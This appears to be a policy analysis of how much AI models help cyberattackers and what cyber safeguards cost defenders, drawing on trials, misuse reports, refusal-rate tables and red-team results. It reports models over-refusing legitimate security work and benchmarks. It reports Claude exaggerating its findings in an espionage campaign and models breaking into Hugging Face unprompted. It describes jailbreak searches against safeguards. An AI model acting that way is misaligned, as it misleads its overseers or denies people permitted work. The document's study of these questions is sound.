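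| Basque and colleagues | 24 novices and 24 experts | Each person did one task with AI and one without | Novices' rate of understanding rose about 98%, to the level of experts |

In the RAND trial, almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technical participants. Participants who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI. Neither the gains in completion rate nor the difference in speed was statistically significant. Novices' gains were largest on the early questions, so the models may have helped mainly by teaching them the basics and keeping them motivated.

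A large effect can fail to reach statistical significance if the groups are small. Suppose 38% of 40 novices working with AI finished, compared with 20% of 40 working without it. These numbers are invented, but the gap matches the trial's 18 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 37 points, which is compatible both with no uplift and with AI tripling the number of successful novices.

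Yu and colleagues found a much clearer effect. Their participants had eight hours to attack a simulated company network and earned points for each security problem they demonstrated. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher than the person without it. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI reached the internal part of the network, compared with three of the 20 without. However, the highest score went to someone working without AI.

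The researchers also let the agent attack the network once by itself. It scored 76, more than the average for people with AI, but never got into the internal network. One run is too little to be sure, but it suggests that a beginner who simply switched the agent on could outscore most experienced testers working alone, though they would still need some skill to get past the outer defences.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why only one found a clear gain. RAND's participants mostly had to complete an attack to count as successful, while Yu's earned credit for partial progress, which makes small gains easier to detect. RAND's participants used chatbots from 2025, while Yu's used a 2026 agent that could run commands itself. Refusals may also have mattered, since half of RAND's AI users had at least one request refused. Yu's team chose a model from the Chinese company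 DeepSeek partly because it seldom interrupted authorised testing.

The AI users more than doubled their scores without Claude Fable, GPT-6 Astra or any other model that Anthropic or OpenAI restricts, so stricter limits on those models would not have denied an attacker this help.

### Who gains most

The RAND and reverse-engineering results both suggest that novices gain more than experts. Contest results are harder to interpret. In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran a competition with 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The one team that solved all 36 challenges was human-only.

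IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported large gains for experienced teams and worse outcomes for less skilled ones, so these ratios don't necessarily show that AI helps weaker teams most. No one assigned AI to teams at random, so the 3.2 figure may partly reflect that better teams were more likely to use an agent. At a later Hack The Box event, 17 of the top 25 teams used one.

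*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 41 contestants, most of them undergraduates, used an AI assistant during a 24-hour contest. Many got stuck because they gave the model poor instructions or too little context. Agents that directed their own work avoided this problem, and the best one would have come second in the contest, at a cost of $96. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the assistant helped. The results suggest that a user's lack of skill limits a chatbot more than it limits an agent.

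RAND found the same when it gave its own challenges to an AI agent. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. In the trial a few months earlier, nearly everyone failed the harder challenges, even with eight hours and a chatbot.

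So the trial's weak results were already out of date when RAND published them in May 2026. But the researchers changed the model, the software around it and the operator together, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from a stronger model. The challenges also had no defenders. By June, an open-weight model had roughly matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tests, so developers can no longer withhold whatever help Opus 4.6 gave novices.

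### The missing comparison

All three controlled experiments compare people with AI to people without it, but real attackers can already use open-weight models. An experiment could measure what a stronger model adds by giving it to some people and the best alternative to others, with safeguards off for both groups.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with this design, on a task unrelated to security. Participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

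Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for cyberattacks. The claim that a stronger model helps attackers more therefore rests on tests of models working alone and the reasonable assumption that people benefit from a better assistant. This evidence could overstate or understate the gain. An attacker who only needs to break into badly maintained systems might gain nothing by switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, while one who needs a new browser exploit might go from no chance of success to a good one. An average speed-up like METR's would hide that difference, so a cyber version should include tasks that people with the weaker model can't finish.

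### What attackers have used models for

Developers' reports on misuse are good evidence of what is possible, but they can't show how common misuse is because they include only the attackers whom the developers caught.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Claude searched for weak targets, collected passwords, helped choose which data to take and drafted the ransom demands. The criminal chose the kind of victim, directed the work and would have had to collect any ransom.

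That November, Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, mostly by running ordinary open-source tools. People chose the targets and made a handful of decisions in each operation, such as whether to move from scouting a target to breaking in. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its findings.

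The same month, Google reported that Russian military hackers had used malware in Ukraine that used an open-weight model to generate commands while running. The hackers still had to write the malware and get it onto the victims' machines.

Most reported misuse was more ordinary. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that attackers mainly use models to speed up existing work, such as gathering information, debugging malware and writing phishing messages, and rarely for new kinds of attack. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (May 2026) drew on OpenAI's reports to argue that the immediate danger was larger and more convincing campaigns, not necessarily attacks that a model carries out from start to finish.

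Such an attack happened two months later. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, the JadePuffer operation in July was the first documented case of ransomware in which a model carried out every step. Someone also used an open-source attack tool that hacked Thailand's finance ministry autonomously. Also in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but no attacker was directing them. In under a year, the number of human decisions in the most automated known attacks fell from a few per operation to almost none.

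### The rise since September

The clearest sign of a wider change comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, affecting organisations in several sectors. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, warns about "agentic offensive frameworks", which connect a model to hacking tools and let it work through an attack. People originally built these programs for authorised testing. Attackers reportedly used the most prominent framework, Artex, against the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

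The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't. It still called them an uplift in capability, because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. They can now take minutes to find a forgotten password or unprotected interface that nobody would have noticed for years.

According to the NCSC, attackers run these frameworks on cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers. Strict defaults on closed models may still hinder attackers who use resellers, because a stolen or resold account normally has the same safeguards as any other. The agency gave no figures for the number of attacks by each route or the size of the rise.

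### A steady share of a larger total

The number of known flaws has grown much faster than in earlier years. The French technology site Clubic reported in November (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*) that VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 by the middle of the month, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, roughly the same share as before.

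That may sound reassuring, but a steady share of a doubled total means that the number of exploited flaws has also doubled:

- In 2025, there were fewer than 50,000 recorded flaws, and 1.4% of 50,000 is 700.
- By mid-November 2026, there were 100,000, and 1.4% of that is 1,400.
- At the same pace, the full year would bring about 114,000 flaws and 1,600 exploited ones.

The share of public flaws that attackers exploited stayed level, so attackers seem to have kept up with the growing number of flaws. If they had been able to use only 700 a year, however many became public, the share would have fallen to about 0.7%. It should also have fallen if AI was mostly finding minor flaws that nobody would want to exploit.

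Attackers may not have needed AI to do so, because every published flaw gives them something new to try, whoever found it. The figures also count flaws instead of victims. One exploited flaw might affect a single company or 10,000, so harm could have risen by much more or much less than double. Some flaws recorded in the autumn will be exploited later, which makes the 2026 share look too low for now.

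VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. At a rate of 1.4%, they would have used about six, but with numbers this small, chance could explain the difference.

British officials were more cautious about the trend. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discovered flaws. The NCSC warned about AI-assisted attacks three weeks later. The two statements are compatible, because attackers can break into more organisations through exposed passwords and old mistakes without exploiting the newly found flaws.

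### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, looked likely to cause the disaster many people had predicted. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The PHP project released fixes on 21 October, but word had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes fears that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

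By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

The decoys showed that at least some attackers had a working exploit within five days and were looking for places to use it, so the difficulty of writing one can't fully explain why there was no disaster in that time. Website owners may have installed the fixes unusually quickly because of the publicity. Attackers may also have broken into sites and waited, in which case the damage would appear weeks later. Five days without a disaster is better evidence of how defenders handle a well-publicized emergency than of what happens with the thousands of flaws that never make the news.

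### Why visible harm has been limited

Models can now carry out much of an attack, but most attacks that victims have reported look like familiar crimes committed faster. There are several plausible explanations for this, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Safeguards are working | Sophisticated attacks rise soon after an open-weight model gains a skill that closed models had blocked |
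| Attackers are short of something else | Break-ins rise, but ransom payments and serious damage rise much less |
| Attackers are slow to adopt AI | Harm keeps rising for months even when no better model appears, and early adopters attack far more victims than other groups |
| Defenders miss the attacks | Later searches of old records find many intrusions that nobody noticed at the time |

Safeguards probably prevented some of the expected harm, though less than developers might hope. Among the RAND participants who met refusals, 40% needed at least three further attempts to get help, which slows people down but doesn't stop the persistent ones. The attackers in the NCSC's cases had other models to use. Safeguards may have done more to deny attackers the rarest skills, such as writing exploits for well-protected software. That would explain why the NCSC's cases involved no new weaknesses,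 but an equally good explanation is that attackers don't need such skills because old weaknesses still work.

The timing of the autumn rise slightly supports the safeguards explanation. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that rivals Mythos 5 at finding known flaws, became widely available in late August, just before the NCSC saw attacks increase. But the attack frameworks were also spreading, and attackers could have caused the rise by using them with older models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, will be a better test because it is comparable to Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. If restrictions on closed models have been holding attackers back, complex intrusions should become noticeably more common in the first months of 2027.

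Other shortages could matter more. An extortion gang has to choose victims, negotiate and launder the money as well as break in. If breaking in takes a fraction f of the gang's time and a model makes that part k times faster, the gang can carry out more attacks by a factor of:

**1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)**

If a model makes breaking in ten times faster, a ransomware gang that used to spend 30% of its time on break-ins can attack only about 1.4 times as many victims, while one that spent 90% can attack more than five times as many. The effect on harm therefore depends on how much of their time gangs spend breaking in, which no one has published and which probably varies a lot between gangs. Spies have no ransom to collect, so faster break-ins may help them more.

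The steady 1.4% share is evidence against a fixed limit on how many flaws attackers can use, but it doesn't show that attackers are making more money from the flaws they use.

Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for skilled attackers. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 95% had used AI for it in the past year, mostly through agents. The survey spread through security communities, so it probably overrepresents enthusiasts, and professionals can use these tools openly. Still, criminals with the same skills are unlikely to be years behind. Less skilled criminals may well have been waiting for something easy to install, which would explain why attacks rose once ready-made frameworks became popular.

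Poor detection could hide a lot of spying, since careful spies try never to be discovered. Ransomware is much harder to miss because the attacker has to announce the attack to get paid. The NCSC also finds the current frameworks noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that later ones may be stealthier. Defenders often can't tell whether an intruder used AI, or which model, so AI's share of ordinary break-ins could be higher than anyone has counted.

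The evidence best fits attackers who already have enough easy targets and now use AI to reach more of them. Investigators could test this by recording which model the attacker used, which weakness they exploited and how much the victim ultimately lost in each case. If the losses come mainly from old weaknesses and open models, stricter defaults on Fable or Astra will do little to reduce them. The case for those defaults would be stronger if losses came from previously unknown flaws, particularly if attackers got the exploits from a closed model.

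## How well safeguards hold and what they cost defenders

Strict defaults are justified only if they hinder attackers more than defenders. Developers publish quite a lot about the effect on attackers because they try to break their own safeguards before each launch. Much of the evidence about defenders comes from complaints from security workers about blocked requests.

### How often the models refuse

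OpenAI tests its models with harmful requests disguised to get past their training. The table shows the results for cyber requests, with the classifiers and other outer safeguards turned off.

| Model | Share of requests refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |
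| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |

Astra's 8.5% failure rate applies only to the model's trained refusals. In ordinary use, a request that gets past these must also get past the classifiers. If the classifiers caught 90% of what the model let through (an invented figure), only 0.85% of these requests would succeed. That assumes the two layers fail independently. If disguises that get past the model also tend to get past the classifiers, the rate would be closer to 8.5%. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

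The requests are also much harder to refuse than normal traffic, because OpenAI had AI attackers write them to get past its earlier models. This biases the comparison toward Astra and against GPT-5.6 Sol, since real attackers will now look for disguises that work on Astra. OpenAI reduced this bias by taking half of the requests from an attacker it had not used to produce training data.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. At GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 41%, the chance would be over 99%. Sol would be nearly five times as likely as Astra to fail on a single request, but less than twice as likely to fail at least once in ten. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and each one gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account.

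OpenAI separately tests models against a persistent automated attacker that adapts to their answers. A model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

A model that refused every request would score 100%, so a high refusal rate isn't always a sign of good safeguards. Luna scored higher than GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. The four-point gap between Luna and Astra is small enough to be due to chance.

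### Attempts to break the whole system

Red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a system's protections so that the developer can repair them, gives a better idea of how the layers work together. Four private companies red-teamed Astra for OpenAI and could see which layer had blocked a request. A jailbreak counted only if it got Astra to do something OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model able to do the task well. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, so OpenAI used ExploitBench to check whether Astra could still write exploits. None of the companies found a jailbreak that met both conditions.

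OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company says it added protections against them. Much of this internal testing could draw on Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard rules, which gave it a big advantage over real attackers. One part of the search, which covered biology as well as cyber, used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100 chip, or almost 23 years on a single chip. Few criminals could match this search, but once somebody has found a jailbreak, others may be able to use it with little effort.

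Testers at the UK institute AISI had earlier found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI then updated them.

As of late July, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, the top grade on its severity scale, for either Fable 5 or Opus 5. The Amazon researchers had shown in June that Fable 5's safeguards could fail in narrower ways. Anthropic gives more detail about Opus 5, which has nearly the same safeguards. Three outside companies attacked an early version of it, using the same example tasks that testers had used on Fable 5:

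- Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, with a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work easily on others.
- 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and also ran an automated attacker, without completing any tasks.
- Gray Swan ran an automated attacker 150 times on each task, also without success.

Even with no successes in 150 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 2%. An attacker who could make thousands of attempts might still get through, unless Anthropic noticed the attempts first.

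Trajectory Labs' result is more useful for estimating risk because it gives some idea of how much time the safeguards add to an attack. Clymer and colleagues' method depends on such measurements. But one success by one team is far too little evidence to show how long a typical skilled attacker would need.

### Whether safeguards have kept pace

A model that gives attackers more uplift needs safeguards that let fewer attempts through. Developers haven't measured uplift directly, but the rise in offensive test scores roughly indicates how much the safeguards needed to improve. The table compares the results given earlier. For Fable 5's offensive skill, it uses Mythos 5's scores because the two share the same underlying model.

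| Measure | Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got past the safeguards | Fell to about a tenth | Fell to about a fifth (trained refusals only) |
| Success rate on multi-stage operations (CyScenarioBench) | 1.9 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| Complete exploits | 10 times as many (Firefox) | 3.4 times the rate (recent V8 flaws) |
| Largest measured increase | 66 times as many exploits (ExploitBench) | 10 times as many targets broken (Sandbox Bench) |

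Both companies' safeguards improved faster than their models' offensive skill when judged by multi-stage operations, but skill grew faster when judged by its largest increases. On the Firefox test, Anthropic's safeguards and its model's skill improved by almost the same factor.

An attacker planning an ordinary intrusion probably has less to gain from Fable 5 than from Opus 4.8, once you account for the extra difficulty of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 could still be worth the effort for an attacker who needs an exploit for well-protected software.

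Anthropic's test may not reflect how well its safeguards work against that second attacker. The test's automated attacker can call the model up to 400 times per task and succeeds only if an automatic check confirms it reached its goal. The goals include encrypting files for ransom, copying stolen data out of a network and exploiting known flaws. Much of this doesn't need the advanced exploit skills that set Mythos 5 apart, so the tenfold improvement may not carry over to the requests where Fable 5 could help attackers most.

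OpenAI's safeguards haven't all improved at the same rate. Astra's trained refusals are much better than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but OpenAI describes Astra's reasoning monitor, the model that reviews suspicious conversations, as comparable to GPT-5.5's. A conversation the monitor misses is far more dangerous with Astra than with GPT-5.5.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

In July, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, because a simple count gives trivial and dangerous ones equal weight. The scale is an early draft that Anthropic is developing with its Glasswing partners. Its five levels run from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four, one critical jailbreak is as serious as 64 low ones.

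Reviewers score each jailbreak on capability gain (how much it helps attackers), breadth, ease of weaponization, and discoverability, then combine the scores into a level. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Discoverability scores range from zero for a technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret to full marks for a public one.

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using AI models. A jailbreak that produced expert-level exploits but worked only for someone unusually good at prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

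Anthropic measures uplift because a serious breach of its rules can be almost harmless. Writing ransomware is in its most strictly prohibited category, but if a jailbreak got Fable 5 to write ransomware no better than what criminals can already download, the jailbreak would score zero for capability gain. That score alone would put it at level 0.

If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same work, the Amazon bypass would get a similarly low rating. Anthropic wants developers and governments to use common terms for these risks. In June, a shared scale might have led officials to ask what the bypass added before they ordered the suspension.

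The combined score sets a minimum, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable technique had revealed one critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, or if the developer could not fix the jailbreak soon.

A rating can go out of date quickly, for example when somebody posts a secret technique online. Reviewers also need to find out what the best alternative tool can do, which may take as much testing as the jailbreak itself. OpenAI's conditions for Astra avoid that work, but they cover only whether the model broke a policy and still performed well, not whether an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

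Outside researchers can report possible jailbreaks to Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws.

### Blocking harmless requests

Most of the requests a classifier blocks may be harmless, even if it is very accurate. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and that the classifier blocks 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It will block 99 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. If the developer could cut the error rate on harmless requests by 85%, the classifier would block about 150 harmless requests and still block the 99 harmful ones.

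Anthropic seems to have managed an improvement of about that size between Fable 5 and Opus 5. It ran both models on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard computing tasks with an emphasis on science and engineering, and Anthropic reports how often the safety classifiers stepped in:

| Model | Calls to the model flagged | Attempts at tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 4% |
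| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |

On FrontierBench, the share of flagged calls fell by 88% from Fable 5 to Opus 5, close to the 85% drop that Anthropic expected for cyber classifiers in general use. But FrontierBench also includes computational biology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 has biology safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8 and handles biology requests that Fable 5 blocks. Looser biology safeguards may explain part of the drop.

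The flags made Fable 5 less useful for work that was mostly unrelated to hacking. It scored 33.7% on FrontierBench, while Opus 5 scored 44.4%. Flagged calls went to Opus 4.8, which scored 18.7% on its own. If Fable 5's flagged attempts succeeded at that rate, and the flagged tasks were no harder than the others, its unflagged attempts averaged about 39%. On those assumptions, the fallback lowered Fable 5's score by about five points, roughly half of its gap with Opus 5.

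Fewer than 5% of early Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback, but the benchmark tasks are longer and more technical than a typical session. Programmers doing advanced work are probably blocked much more often than the average user.

Most of the blocks come from the classifiers rather than the model's own refusals. When Anthropic tested it without classifiers, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Anthropic can therefore fix most false alarms by improving the classifiers, without retraining the model.

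Opus 5's more selective classifiers seem to protect nearly as well as Fable 5's. They caught nearly as many harmful requests, and Anthropic's automated attacker had very little success against either model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, called this "a great trade" for anyone who can accept 99% protection instead of 100%, and asked why Anthropic couldn't do the same for Fable. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic loosened Fable's limits in version 5.1. Some of Fable 5's early blocks therefore probably did little for security.

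False alarms also make it harder for outsiders to check what a model can do. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate was 100% on ProgramBench, a test in which a model gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write new code that behaves the same way. The classifiers may have mistaken this for an attempt to find flaws in somebody else's software. Some testers also withheld their private questions because of Anthropic's data retention policy.

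### What approved defenders gain

Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the same OpenAI models with fewer restrictions, so its results show how much security work the default safeguards prevent. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed in OpenAI's tests.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
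| Authorised red-teaming of computer systems | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A proof-of-concept exploit shows that an attacker could take advantage of a flaw in practice. Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at writing exploits, but it gives users without approval slightly less help writing them than the older model does.

Defenders need this help because it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it, says Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, in a Ukrainian article about AI refusing security work (InternetUA, *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки*, 2026). The flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. A researcher who can't check this has to drop the finding or leave the maintainer to investigate it.

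With Blue, both models completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. But Astra completed only 3.5% of a wider set of advanced security requests. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Blue supports defensive work without removing every limit. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the completion rates don't show whether a failure was a refusal or a mistake.

Because the difference is so large, OpenAI has to vet applicants carefully. If criminals could easily get Blue accounts, the default limits would mainly stop honest people who hadn't applied.

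### Complaints from outside the programmes

Some blocks are mistakes and others are deliberate, and techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) complains about both. The blogger, a product engineer, asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product under development. Claude Code found a problem with a one-line fix, but the safeguards interrupted the work. Anthropic's categories treat fixing a known flaw as benign, so this block was probably an error that a better classifier could avoid. The engineer also wanted to know whether attackers could adapt public exploits against the product. Anthropic's defaults deliberately block exploit development, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't help with that request.

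The engineer could have applied for an exemption but objected to waiting several business days, sending an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. That process is demanding for someone who wants to make a small fix. It is also harder for individuals and small firms than for a large company, which can spread the effort of applying across a security team.

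InternetUA reports complaints that even verified users can send the same request on different days and get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal. When Fable 5 came out in June, TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* reported that many security experts found the model's restrictions haphazard.

Access also depends on where a defender works. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to organisations in only 15 countries by June. OpenAI is adding restrictions on trusted access in places it considers high-risk. These limits may keep the models from hostile groups, but they also exclude defenders such as hospitals, which can run the same software as American hospitals and face the same criminals.

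Delays matter most during an attack. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that when a model refuses to explain malware or a working exploit, the analyst has to do the work by hand while the incident continues. It says attackers aren't slowed in this way. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* argues that blanket refusals do little against determined attackers, who can use jailbroken or open-weight models.

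Attackers do have alternatives, as both companies say, but open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 have trailed the best closed ones at writing exploits. Refusing to write a difficult exploit can therefore deny attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere, while refusing to explain malware slows defenders and does little to hinder attackers. Anthropic's categories already treat studying malware as benign, so its classifiers should allow it.

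Some people in the industry consider the delays reasonable. Jeff Crume, an IBM engineer, says in IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats* that safeguards which may slow performance are just part of the job. It is hard to tell how common this view is, because people with a serious complaint are more likely to speak up. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much time defenders lose to blocks or how many flaws stay unfixed because of them.

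Some defenders have switched to other models. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, told InternetUA that the restrictions push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open-weight models such as GLM. Those researchers then have no better tools than the attackers, and Anthropic and OpenAI lose the chance to learn from how defenders work.

Looser defaults wouldn't bring back all of these defenders. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, says his colleagues look for vulnerabilities and build exploits on local systems so that the details never leave the company. An unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. For such work, a developer's promise to store less data may matter more than a model that allows more requests.

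The developers accept much of the criticism. Anthropic says it would prefer to allow many of the harmless requests it blocks, and it has cut false alarms with each new version of Fable since the summer. It also doesn't require data retention for ordinary use of Opus 5, so a business worried about confidentiality can use that model to check its source code. OpenAI calls action against whole accounts "a coarse tool" that may block valuable defensive work, and says this is why it expanded trusted access. It hopes more precise safeguards and stronger verification will let it permit more.

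More precise safeguards still won't help an honest defender who needs an exploit but doesn't qualify for approval. To help that person, the developer would have to extend its vetting to more people or accept more risk from users it hasn't vetted.
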